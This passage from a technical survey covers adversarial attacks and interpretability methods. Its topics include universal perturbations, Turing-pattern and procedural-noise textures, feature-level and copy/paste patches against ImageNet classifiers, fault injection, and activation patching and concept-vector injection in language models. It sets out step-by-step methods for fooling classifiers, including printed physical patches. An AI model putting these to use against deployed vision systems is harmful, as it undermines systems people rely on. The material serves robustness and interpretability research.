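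The paper calls map 3 the most robust of the six, but its FVS is about ten thousand times smaller than map 1's, which suggests that the network may barely use map 3 at all. This is an inference from the published numbers, not a finding of the paper. FVS is a squared distance, so map 3 moves about a hundredth as far as map 1. The channel's scale alone could explain that difference, but FMA uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking a channel wouldn't lower its FAS. Stronger evidence is that map 3's FAS hardly changes with the length of the attack. It is 3.45% after three steps and 3.91% after twenty, while map 1's rises from 58.85% to 67.72%. If map 3 were almost always zero, its gradient would be zero too, and the attack would leave little more than the random noise it started with. Setting map 3 to a constant and measuring the accuracy again would test this explanation.

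A high FAS also needs careful interpretation. All six maps receive the same pixels, so a picture that FMA computes through map 1 also changes the other five. The six scores add up to 285%, so they can't be separate shares of the network's errors.

The scores can help find pictures that a network misclassifies, whether or not the high-scoring maps cause the errors. DeepFeature finds the five maps with the highest FVS and selects the test pictures that move them most. The same SVHN network misclassified 73.0% of the pictures in a 5% selection, compared with 53.2% for the best competing method and 28.8% for random choice. Retraining on DeepFeature's selection raised accuracy by 7.10 percentage points, compared with 3.85 for randomly chosen pictures.

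In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) perturb both the input images and the channels of the last convolutional layer. They rank the channels by several measures of vulnerability.

### Writing errors into a map

Hardware faults can replace activations without an attacker. A stray particle can flip a bit in a chip during a calculation, and safety standards for cars require protection against such errors. Doing every calculation twice and comparing the results can catch them, but it doubles the computation. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) looks for the feature maps in which an error would do the most harm, so that a system can repeat the calculations for only those maps.

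They define a map's vulnerability as a product of two probabilities:

vulnerability = (chance that an error starts in this map) × (chance that it then corrupts the answer)

A feature map's estimated vulnerability is its share of the network's multiplications times the chance that an error in it changes the answer. A map with 2% of the multiplications and a 5% chance of a changed answer has a vulnerability of 0.1%. A map with 0.5% of the multiplications and a 10% chance scores only 0.05%, although each error in it is more likely to change the answer.

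For the second factor, they inject errors. They run the network on a picture it classifies correctly, overwrite one randomly chosen activation in the map and let the rest of the network finish. The new value is either a random one within the range seen in training or the old value with one bit flipped. For instance, flipping the bit worth 64 in an 8-bit activation of 5 gives 69. The kind of error affected the total number of wrong answers but hardly changed each map's share of them.

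Most injections leave the label unchanged, so ranking maps by counting wrong labels takes many runs. The researchers instead use the average absolute change in the loss. If an error lowers the probability of the true class from 0.9 to 0.6, the label may stay the same, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. With this measure, 256 injections per map gave nearly the same ranking of ResNet-50's maps as 2,048.

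On average across the networks studied, fewer than a third of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the vulnerability. In SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, duplicating the most vulnerable maps detected 90% of the harmful errors for less than 30% more computation. The reported tenfold gain in resilience comes from this result, since only a tenth of the harmful errors remain undetected. Other networks gained less, but in all of them the share of errors detected was larger than the share of computation added.

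Duplication lets the system detect a difference between two copies of a map, but it doesn't make the tail less sensitive to wrong values. It also doesn't protect against adversarial examples, because the same altered picture would produce the same values in both copies. HarDNN and DeepFeature can identify different maps as vulnerable. A fault that overwrites a map may ruin the answer even if the map is hard to disturb through the pixels, because the fault can insert a value whether or not any picture could produce it.

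### Generating activations for a class

Replacement can also supply a complete set of plausible activations. Seo, Lee and Kwak (2021), in *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks*, generate inputs for the final layer of a classifier using only that layer's weights. Because each logit is the dot product of a class's weight vector and the activations below, training on the usual loss pulls the activations of each class towards the direction of its weight vector. If wᵢ is the weight vector of class i and a is a vector of activations, both rescaled to length 1, the researchers assume that

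probability of a, given class i ∝ exp(κ · wᵢ · a)

This is the *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, a bell curve for directions, and κ sets how tightly the samples cluster around wᵢ. One can find out without any images how the network relates "truck" to the other classes, by drawing many directions around the "truck" weights, feeding them to the final layer and averaging the resulting probabilities.

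The model leaves out the lengths of the vectors. Seo and colleagues tested how much this matters by rescaling all activations and weight vectors in trained ImageNet networks to length 1. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% for ResNet-50 and from 69.8% to 67.1% for the smaller ResNet-18, so most of the information used for classification is in the vectors' directions.

They then used the averaged probabilities to train a smaller "student" network to imitate a "teacher", a technique called *knowledge distillation*. On CIFAR-100, a student trained without a teacher reached 73.26% accuracy, and imitating the averages raised this to 74.32%. Standard distillation, which runs the teacher on every training picture, gave 74.92%. Using both gave 75.21%, close to the teacher's 75.61%. The generated activations therefore contain information about how the teacher relates classes.

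The sampled vectors needn't be activations that the teacher could produce. Weight vectors usually contain negative numbers, and so do many of the directions sampled around them. If the layer below ends in a ReLU, no image can produce a vector with negative numbers. This does no harm in distillation, where the aim is to learn what the final layer computes, but it would matter if someone used a misclassified sample as evidence of an adversarial example.

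### Feeding synthetic activations to language models

Most recent work on replacement concerns language models. A language model keeps a vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers can overwrite the vector, or add another vector to it, at any layer and token.

In *activation patching*, the new values come from another real prompt. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) takes pairs of prompts that differ only in their instruction, copies the residual stream from one prompt into the other at chosen tokens, and counts how often the answer flips. Each copied vector is reachable by itself, but the combination may not be, since the vectors at neighbouring tokens come from a different prompt.

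*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) distinguishes editing the prompt from replacing residual stream vectors, either with vectors from a matched prompt or with random vectors of the same length as the originals. If a replacement changes the answer, the residual stream at those layers and that token carried something important. But a replacement changes everything the vector encodes at once, so it doesn't identify which feature mattered.

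Other experiments add a synthetic vector to a natural one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector for a concept is the difference between a model's activations in two scenarios that differ in one respect. The experimenters told the model in a prompt that concepts might be injected, asked it to report any, and injected the vector. In some runs the model reported the concept before the injection had affected any text it could have read back, so the vector must have affected the answer through the later layers.

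*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a more controlled version. The experimenters inject a vector at one of ten labelled tokens in a prompt, or at none, and the model has to answer with the right label or "none". The text is the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answers must come from the injection. Shuffling the labels tests whether the model has merely linked certain positions with certain labels.

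The size of these injections, like a perturbation budget in feature space, needs a unit. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds α times a normalised concept vector. If that vector has length 1, setting α = 10 adds a vector a fifth as long as a residual stream of length 50, but a tenth as long as one of length 100. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) multiplies the injection by the typical length of the residual stream at the chosen layer, so the same α gives the same change relative to that length at every layer.

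It is also possible to train a network to generate whole activation vectors. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) does this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training mixes a real activation vector z₀ with random noise e:

z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · e

The network learns to predict e − z₀ from the mixture. Generating a new vector starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predictions back to t = 0 in small steps. For example, with z₀ = 4 and e = −2, the mixture halfway is 1 and the correct prediction is −6. Going back by half a unit of t gives 1 + (−6) × (−0.5) = 4, which recovers z₀. This method learns from real activations, whereas Seo and colleagues' formula uses only the weights. But a generated vector can resemble real activations even if no input produces it, and Mishra and colleagues' argument about steered activations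 seems to apply to these samples too.

### When the tail treats synthetic activations differently

An experiment on GPT-2, an early language model, suggests that even small departures from real activations can matter. Researchers had found that real activation vectors in an early layer sit on plateaus, meaning that changing them slightly has little effect on later layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built synthetic vectors by adding up directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The synthetic vectors had no such plateaus around them, even when they had the statistical properties that made them behave like real ones in another test. The later layers may therefore look more fragile around a synthetic vector than around any real one.

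A larger departure can activate parts of the tail that real inputs never use. Suppose a tail computes the score

s = h₁ − 10 · ReLU(h₂ − 3)

and h₂ lies between 0 and 2 for every real input. The ReLU term is then always zero, and the score is simply h₁. If h₁ is 2 and a researcher sets h₂ to 4, the score falls from 2 to −8 and the answer flips. The tail really does depend on h₂ at that value, but h₂ plays no part in how the network handles real inputs.

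*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common methods of replacing activations push them away from their natural distribution. This is often harmless, but the paper constructs examples in which the new values activate a hidden pathway and still produce the answer the researcher expected. The experiment then seems to confirm a false hypothesis about the network.

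Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often successful replacements work through hidden pathways. He planted such pathways in trained language models, so he knew which successful replacements had used them. He then built a test that detects units in later layers operating outside their normal range. When a pathway left such traces, the test separated replacements that had used it from those that hadn't, with a score between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Optimising the replacement to get a particular answer led it to use the hidden pathways in models of every size tested.

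In unmodified models, the problem was usually small. At most 0.8% of successful replacements in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on units outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one setting, where an optimised method edited the last token to change whether a verb agreed with its subject. Liu treats these successes as possible rather than proven cases of the wrong mechanism. His test checks units individually, so it could also miss pathways that use unusual combinations of normal values.

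What a changed answer supports depends on whether an input produced the activations and on whether that input has a true class.

| Operation | What is altered | Is the state reachable? | What a changed answer supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | All the pixels, usually starting from noise | Yes, the computed picture produces it | The pattern is enough to produce the label, but there is usually no true class for the label to contradict |
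| Disrupting | The pixels of a real picture, within a budget | Yes, by a permitted input | An adversarial example exists if the true class is unchanged, but the fault may lie in other maps |
| Replacing | Activations inside the running network | Unknown, unless someone finds an input that produces it or proves that none can | The tail depends on the replaced values, but real inputs may never produce them |

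## Single patterns that mislead a network on most images

Most of the attacks described so far compute a separate change for each picture. A *universal perturbation* is one small pattern, fixed in advance, that changes a network's answer on most pictures when someone adds it to them. If v is the pattern and ε the budget, then

‖v‖ ≤ ε, and f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most pictures x

A pattern's *fooling rate* is the share of pictures whose label the pattern changes. The new label is compared with the network's earlier answer, not the true class, so the rate also counts pictures the network had already got wrong.

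Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns as follows.

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take a training picture x. If adding v already changes its label, go on to the next picture.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that gives x + v a different label from x, and add it to v.
4. Project v back into the budget.
5. Go through the pictures repeatedly until the fooling rate on them reaches a chosen target.

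Each pattern was computed from 10,000 training pictures and changed each pixel value by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps. On 50,000 new ImageNet pictures, the fooling rate was 77.8% for VGG-19, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and 93.7% for the smaller VGG-F. Even a pattern computed from 500 training pictures, half the number of ImageNet classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures. The pattern for VGG-19 also changed at least 53.6% of the labels given by each of five other networks. Retraining VGG-F on pictures with such patterns helped only a little, since a newly computed pattern still fooled it on 76.2% of pictures.

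The rates in this section come from convolutional networks designed in 2018 or earlier and may not hold for current designs such as vision transformers.

Surprisingly, changes computed for different pictures add up to an effective pattern instead of cancelling out. To find out why, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest label-changing perturbation for each of many pictures and found that these perturbations lie mostly in a small number of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 main directions fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for random noise of the same L2 length and 85% for a universal perturbation from their algorithm.

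### A pattern made without pictures

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, wanted an attack that needs only the network. They feed it the pattern alone and search for one that drives all the convolutional layers at once, which is activation maximisation on a tight pixel budget. If aᵢ(v) is the mean activation of layer i after ReLU, the search solves

minimise −log( a₁(v) × a₂(v) × … × a_K(v) ), subject to ‖v‖∞ < 10

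The search starts from random noise, follows the gradient and clips the pattern after every step. Multiplying the layers' mean activations keeps the search from raising some means while leaving others low. For example, two layers with means of 1 and 9 have the same sum as two with means of 5, but their product is 9 instead of 25.

The pattern's false responses are meant to overwhelm those of any photograph, leaving later layers with little information about what the photograph shows. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because the search never combines the pattern with a photograph. In the first layer, the pattern's weighted sums add to the photograph's, but after a ReLU, the response to the combined image is generally not the sum of the separate responses.

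The fooling rates were 81.6% for VGG-F, 80.9% for CaffeNet, 56.4% for GoogLeNet, 47.1% for VGG-16 and 43.6% for VGG-19. A pattern changed 41.3% of labels on average when applied to a network other than the one used to make it. Patterns made on other networks fooled VGG-19 at rates between 37.6% and 42.0%, almost as high as the rate for its own pattern, so most of the effect there isn't specific to the network. The method isn't always data-free, since the search may stop when the fooling rate on a small set of held-out pictures peaks.

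Mopuri and Garg also tried the patterns on networks with the same designs but trained to recognise places. The fooling rate for VGG-16 changed by 4 percentage points, compared with 19 for a pattern from the original algorithm. If both changes were falls, the original pattern would still have the higher fooling rate, at about 59% against 43%.

### Regular textures

Many universal perturbations look like stripes, spots or mazes. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, got such textures by looking for the one direction in which a head is most expansive across many pictures. With J_h(x) for the head's Jacobian at picture x, they solve

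maximise the sum over x of ‖J_h(x) v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖∞ = 10

The solution is a generalised *singular vector*, the direction that a matrix stretches most. The exponent q, usually set to 10, controls how much weight the largest feature changes get. With only 64 pictures, the best patterns reached fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. Layers near the input generally gave better patterns than those near the output.

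A larger feature change did not always mean a higher fooling rate. In VGG-19, the pattern for one early layer had a singular value of 785 and fooled the network on 60% of pictures, while the pattern for a later layer had a value of 3,064 and fooled it on 52%. Raw feature-space distances aren't comparable between layers, so the singular value alone is not enough to identify the most vulnerable layer.

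Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, explain where the textures come from. When q is 2, the search repeats one update:

v ← sign( JᵀJ v ), with JᵀJ summed over the pictures

For the first layer, J = DM, where M is the convolution and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Only D depends on the image. If every unit is on for about the same share c of images, the average of JᵀJ is about c · MᵀM. Except at the borders, MᵀM is itself a convolution, so the update slides one fixed filter over the pattern and keeps only the signs of the result.

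A similar rule generates *Turing patterns*, the stripes and spots that Alan Turing derived in 1952 from chemicals that react and spread. It gives nearby cells positive weights and cells slightly farther away negative ones. With the weights (−1, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, −1) and a row of alternating stripes three cells wide, the middle cell of a positive stripe gets a sum of 4 and its edge cells get ⅔. All three stay positive, so the stripes persist.

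For deeper layers, the argument further assumes that the on-off states of different layers are independent and that correlations between units depend only on their relative positions. The explanation also fits a result from Tursynbek and colleagues, who found that the singular-vector pattern's form and fooling rate hardly changed when they computed it from plain white images.

They then made Turing patterns directly. Random patterns with the same budget of 10 changed 52.8% of labels on MobileNetV2, 52.6% on VGG-19 and 45.3% on Inception-V3. They also tuned the filter, and in some runs the starting grid, by trial and error, using only the network's predictions on 512 pictures. This raised the rates to as much as 94.8%, 79.7% and 54.2%, respectively. Many of the tuned patterns were close to a single wave. Removing all but the strongest frequencies from one VGG-19 pattern left its fooling rate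 almost unchanged.

Textures from computer graphics have a similar effect. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested 1,000 patterns each of Perlin noise, which artists use for natural-looking surfaces, and Gabor noise, which consists of many small striped patches. They set only four parameters per pattern, all at random. With a budget of 16, Inception-V3 misclassified 57.7% of pictures under the median Perlin pattern and 49.1% under the median Gabor pattern, compared with 27.0% under random pixel noise and 22.3% of unaltered pictures. These rates include errors the network also makes on clean pictures, so they aren't comparable with the fooling rates above.

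*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) adds two more kinds of graphics noise, Simplex and Worley. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) uses singular vectors again and limits how many pixels the pattern may change.

### Patterns that override the picture's features

An ordinary universal perturbation only has to change the label. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, looked for a pattern that determines it, so that the network gives nearly the same output for the pattern alone as for the pattern plus any photograph. With f for the logits, they

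minimise the average over x of 1 − cos( f(v), f(x + v) ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 10

This cosine distance ignores the lengths of the two outputs. The search needs photographs but no labels.

VGG-19 labelled its dominant pattern "common iguana" with a confidence that rounded to 100%, and gave the same label to 92.9% of photographs with the pattern added. Ye and colleagues call this share the *dominance ratio*. It was 84.4% for ResNet-152 ("theater curtain"), 84.1% for VGG-16 ("sock") and 77.5% for DenseNet-121 ("carton"). With patterns from the original algorithm, VGG-19's most common label covered only 15.7% of photographs.

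The table compares fooling rates on VGG-19 for the patterns with a budget of 10. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't all use the same test pictures or the same trained copy of the network.

| Pattern | Pictures used to make it | Fooling rate on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 10,000 | 77.8% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None required | 43.6% |
| Singular vector | 64 | 60% |
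| Random Turing pattern | None | 52.6% |
| Tuned Turing pattern | 512 | 79.7% |
| Dominant pattern | 40,000 | 97.5% |

A random Turing pattern worked better here than Fast Feature Fool, even though making it required no access to the network. Maximizing the activations in every layer, as Fast Feature Fool tries to do, is therefore not the most effective way to disrupt this network's answer.

At each ReLU layer of VGG-19, Ye and colleagues also compared the feature maps of the altered photograph with those of the original photograph and those of the dominant pattern alone. With depth, the altered photograph's maps became less like the original's and more like the pattern's, and the pattern fully dominated them by the last convolutional layer. The head therefore produces nearly the same output for photographs of many different things once they contain the pattern.

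A second experiment, which kept VGG-19's convolutional layers and trained new final layers to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, supports this. The new network was 87.0% accurate, but with the old pattern added, it labelled 99.99% of the pictures "frog". The new final layers had played no part in making the pattern, so its effect must arise in the layers that the two networks share. Other networks that reuse a public network's early layers may have the same weakness.

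The paper's own results contradict its description of dominant patterns as independent of data. VGG-19's pattern belonged to the iguana class when the search used photographs from ImageNet or COCO. When the search used artificial pictures from only four classes, the pattern's class changed to spider monkey and the dominance ratio fell to 55.3%.

### Patches that stand for a class

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, made patterns out of a few pixels from an existing picture, the *canvas*. The canvas is full-sized, but the finished pattern covers only 1% to 10% of it. A mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 at each position, blends the canvas x_c with a picture x_n from another class:

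x̃ = m · x_c + (1 − m) · x_n

The search adjusts the mask to make the network assign x̃ to a target class, with a penalty on the mask's total size. Zhao and colleagues then keep only the positions with the highest mask values and paste those canvas pixels into new pictures. The patches can be plainly visible because a pasted pixel may differ by any amount from the one it replaces.

A patch's *predictive power* is the share of other-class images that it moves to the target class, divided by the network's accuracy on real images of that class. For ResNet-50, patches covering 5% of the image had an average predictive power of 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 on 50 ImageNet classes. The averages were 0.88 and 0.94 for patches covering 10% of the image, and close to zero for patches covering 1%.

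The ratio of a patch's success rate to the network's accuracy on real images of the target class can be misleading when that accuracy is low. The 5% patch for "chain" scored 2.39, but the network recognised only 26% of real chains, so the patch worked on about 62% of pictures. A universal perturbation aimed at a class had similar success, although it could change every pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. It worked on 62% of pictures across the CIFAR-10 classes and 61% across the ImageNet classes.

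Many of the patches contain recognisable parts of the target object, and patches from an adversarially trained network have simpler, clearer shapes. But patches can work without a recognisable shape. When the search could also repaint the canvas, the ImageNet patches lost any visible meaning and gathered in the corners of the picture. Their predictive power was still 0.67 for "analog clock" and 0.82 for "bagel", compared with 0.71 and 1.00 for patches of real pixels, but it was only 0.16 for "tabby", compared with 0.55.

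### Shared sensitivity or real features

Universal perturbations may work because the network is sensitive in the same directions for almost all pictures, whatever those directions look like. Or they may carry features that the network learned from real pictures of another class. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) favour the second explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They analysed the logits for pictures and perturbations as separate inputs and concluded that universal perturbations contain dominant features, and that the pictures behave like noise relative to them.

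A pattern's dominance is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, because the pattern may raise the "iguana" logit for every photograph without containing anything found in real iguanas. The test with 100 shared directions is also ambiguous. The smallest change that alters a picture's label moves the picture towards another class, so the shared directions could contain features of other classes.

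The textures are better evidence for shared sensitivity. White images contain no objects, yet they yield nearly the same singular-vector pattern as photographs. Random Turing and procedural patterns mislead networks although nobody designed them to target a class. If they carried the features of one class, most of the errors should fall in that class, but for about 90% of the Gabor patterns, the most common wrong label covered at most 9% of pictures. Some textures evidently do resemble a class, though. With one Gabor pattern, 37.8% of the fooled pictures were labeled "window screen", and Perlin patterns often produced the labels "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain".

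A more direct test is to train a new network on pictures that contain the patterns, labelled with the patterns' target classes, and then show it ordinary pictures. If it recognises the real classes, the patterns must contain features that real pictures share. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) examined how well such features in targeted universal perturbations generalise and transfer. The signal was much weaker than in perturbations made for single pictures, so real class features probably explain only part of the patterns' effect. But the patterns seem closer to human vision than single-picture perturbations do in other ways, because their effect is concentrated in meaningful local regions and doesn't depend much on position.

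Dominant patterns are the hardest case to classify. The change from "iguana" to "frog" suggests that VGG-19's pattern contains something common to both animals, since a frog is arguably the CIFAR-10 class most like an iguana. But this result comes from one pattern on one network, and the new final layers had to choose one of ten labels. Training a new network on pictures with the pattern, labelled "iguana", and testing it on real iguanas would give much stronger evidence.

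## Turning a synthetic feature into a flaw people can describe

A universal perturbation shows that a network has a weakness, but it gives people little idea which ordinary photographs the network will get wrong. Most pixel-level perturbations look like random or lightly textured noise when amplified enough to see. People can't describe what such a pattern contains, so they can't look for it in real scenes.

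In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) wanted attacks that people can describe. They took the idea from the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eye-like spots that stun predators. The spots work on many predators and against many backgrounds, and anyone can describe them.

To get comparable patterns, they changed the hidden activations of an image generator and called the results *feature-level* adversarial examples. A generator has learned to produce realistic pictures, so changes to its feature maps tend to appear as shapes, colours and textures. Most earlier attacks that made visible changes by editing a generator targeted small classifiers trained on simple data sets. This attack works on ImageNet networks and is meant to diagnose them.

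### Editing the generator

The generator is BigGAN, which produces pictures of ImageNet classes, and the network under test is usually a ResNet-50. The attacker keeps both networks' weights fixed and changes the activations in one of the generator's hidden layers. The attack has four versions.

- In a *patch* attack, the altered generator produces a small square picture. The attacker pastes it into a photograph, where it covers a sixteenth of the area.
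- In a *region* attack, the attacker starts from a generated picture and picks a square covering an eighth of the layer. New activations replace the old ones in every channel within that square, and the rest of the generator turns the edited layer into a picture.
- To make a *generalised patch*, the attacker compares the pictures before and after a region attack, smooths the differences and cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most. The cut-out can have any shape and can go into any photograph.
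- In a *channel* attack, the attacker replaces a quarter of the channels across the whole layer, which changes textures throughout the picture.

Patch attacks generally worked best. Universal channel attacks were hard to find, so the researchers settled for ones that work on generated pictures of a single class.

The perturbation budget here is a share of the picture or of the generator's layer, and within that share a change can have any size. The search for the change δ solves

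minimise over δ: the average over x, t and l of [ L(C(a), y_target) + R(a) ], with a = A(x, δ, t, l)

Here x is a background picture, t is a random distortion and l is a position. A builds the finished picture a from them, C is the network under test, and L is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. For patches, the distortions include blur, noise, rotation and changes of colour and perspective. Because the background, distortion and position all vary at random, the feature can't depend on any particular combination of them, so a description of it is more likely to hold for other pictures.

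### Keeping the target class out of the patch

A patch that simply showed a fly might make the network answer "fly", but this would reveal no flaw, since the picture would contain a fly. The term R discourages such patches. With p for the patch by itself,

R(a) = λ₁ · TV(a) + λ₂ · L_D(p) + λ₃ · H(C′(p)) − λ₄ · L(C′(p), y_target)

The λs are weights, and TV is total variation, which penalises fine patterns. The other three are the *disguise* terms:

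- L_D comes from a discriminator, a network that learned alongside the generator to tell real pictures from generated ones. It is low when the patch looks real.
- H is the entropy of a second classifier's answer. It is low when that classifier is confident that the patch shows some particular class.
- The last term, which the formula subtracts, rewards patches that the second classifier doesn't assign to the target class.

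Suppose the target is "pufferfish". If the second classifier gives a patch a probability of 0.9 for "crane", 0.05 for "pufferfish" and 0.05 for a third class, the entropy is 0.39 and the loss for "pufferfish" is 3.0. If it gives "crane" and "pufferfish" 0.5 each, both numbers are 0.69. The first patch is better on both terms because its entropy is lower and its loss is higher. The search objective does not specify that the patch should look like a crane.

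One of the published patches looks like a crane but has "pufferfish" as its target. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that its colours and patterning also resemble a pufferfish's, and that these may stand out more once the patch is shrunk to fit into a photograph. They write that a patch is arguably not adversarial to the extent that it resembles its target.

### How well the patches work

The researchers compared seven methods. One used the generator and all three disguise terms, and four others each left out one of those components. Another kept the generator but dropped all the disguise terms, and the last optimised the pixels directly, without the generator or the disguise terms. For each method, they made universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the network did not label as the target class when given the patch alone. They averaged the network's confidence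 in the target class over 100 pictures per patch.

Of the seven methods, the pixel-level one produced the least effective patches and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. The full method and the version without the discriminator produced the most realistic patches, so the discriminator seems to have added little realism. "Realistic" means that another network, Inception-V3, labelled the patch with high confidence. Neither this score nor the disguise check involved human viewers.

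As a baseline, the researchers pasted in ordinary pictures of the target class. The mean confidence in that class was only 0.0024, and 0.0018 when they used pieces cut from the centres of such pictures. An even spread over 1,000 classes would give 0.001. A small photograph of the target object therefore hardly affects the answer, so the synthetic patches must do more than depict that object.

To test the patches physically, the researchers made another 100 disguised patches, printed the ten most effective and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a toaster and a pair of sunglasses. The network recognised all nine objects without a patch. With a patch present, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half the same patches' digital result. The standard deviation was 0.318, so the results varied greatly between photographs.

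Patches made using a group of seven other networks often failed on ResNet-50, though a sizeable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1. Adversarial training on the attacks improved accuracy at telling apart similar classes, such as lion and tiger, by an average of 42 percentage points across five pairs.

### From coloured circles to a traffic light

For one pair of classes, "bee" and "fly", the researchers looked for patches that would make the network label any photograph of a bee as a fly. A pixel-level patch contained fine patterns and no coherent objects. The feature-level patches, made without the disguise terms, showed coloured circles.

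This suggested that the network classifies a bee alongside coloured balls as a fly. Someone then had to think of a natural object with coloured circles, such as a traffic light. The network was initially 55% confident that a picture of a bee showed a bee. After the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into the picture, the network was 97% confident that it showed a fly.

This is called a *copy/paste* attack, and it is stronger evidence than the synthetic patch. The search tuned the patch against this particular network, so the error may come from faint patterns that nobody notices rather than from the circles. The photograph of the traffic light was not tuned this way, but it shares the feature a person saw in the patch. It would probably have failed if that person had guessed wrong about the cause.

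The test doesn't fully establish the cause. A traffic light also has a dark casing and a vertical shape, and pasting it in covers part of the picture. Pasting in plain coloured discs, and then a grey rectangle of the same size, would show whether the circles are the cause.

How surprising the result is also depends on how many photographs the researchers tried. They used four pairs of classes and limited themselves to ten natural patches for each of three pairs, but they don't report how many of these failed. For each pair they show only the six pictures, out of 50, in which confidence in the target class rose most. Even if all six fooled the network, the success rate could be as low as 12%. For the fourth pair, they pasted bees into pictures of traffic lights to get the label "fly". They didn't apply the limit of ten to this pair, and they don't claim that the pictures are adversarial. Casper,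 Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) count it as a failure in a follow-up, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. The traffic light is good evidence that such a flaw exists, but it doesn't show how often the flaw matters.

Some associations found this way are sensible, such as the barber-pole stripes in patches for "barbershop". Patches for "bikini", however, showed a particular type of skin, which the researchers consider a harmful bias.

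### Activation atlases

The copy/paste test is older than feature-level attacks. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, got their ideas for what to paste from a map of a network's hidden activations. To build an atlas for one layer of InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet), they

1. fed the network a million training pictures and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each;
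2. laid the vectors out on a plane, with similar ones close together;
3. drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell;
4. used feature inversion to turn each average into a small picture;
5. estimated how much each average supports each class, by multiplying the activations by the gradient of that class's logit.

The fifth step lets us compare two classes. Suppose a cell's average activations are (2, 1), and the gradients are (3, −1) for "great white shark" and (1, 2) for "grey whale". The cell then contributes 2×3 + 1×(−1) = 5 to the shark and 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 to the whale, so it favours the shark by 1.

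In the real comparison of these classes, one of the cells that favoured the shark looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". In another comparison, a shiny round shape that supported "steam locomotive" also separated "scuba diver" from "snorkel", apparently because the shape resembles an air tank.

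Carter and colleagues tested ten patches of this kind on 1,000 training pictures of the relevant class and compared them with patches of random noise, to check that they didn't work merely by hiding the original object. The ten patches produced the intended label in about two pictures out of five, or one in two with the best corner and size for each picture. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that noodles in the corner of a picture of a frying pan made the network label it "wok" 45% of the time, and that some other patches worked up to 93% of the time. These success rates are more informative than a few selected pictures, though Carter and colleagues note that optimised adversarial patches are far more reliable.

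The noodles and the baseball reveal different kinds of error. The training set probably contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. If so, the network learned a real correlation, but noodles don't make a pan a wok. Sharks and baseballs have no such correlation, so that error comes from the network using one detector for two things that look alike.

An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled pictures, not what happens when they occur in unusual combinations. To find out whether feature-level attacks have an advantage here, Casper and colleagues tried a simpler method inspired by the atlas. They used activation maximisation to draw typical inputs for the two classes in each pair and compared them. Their patches had suggested that a blue object makes the network classify an Indian elephant as African, but the drawings of African elephants were no bluer than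 those of Indian ones. The drawings for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light. This makes sense because the patches were optimised on pictures of the source class, so the search finds what moves a bee towards "fly", which may be quite different from what a typical fly looks like.

### Describing single units

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined the 512 individual channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. They marked the places where each channel's activation was in its top 0.5%, then searched for a logical formula, built from labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT, that covers the same places. They scored each formula by dividing the area it shares with the channel by the area that either covers. If a channel responds to 100 pixels, a formula covers 200 and they share 50, the score is 50 / 250 = 0.2.

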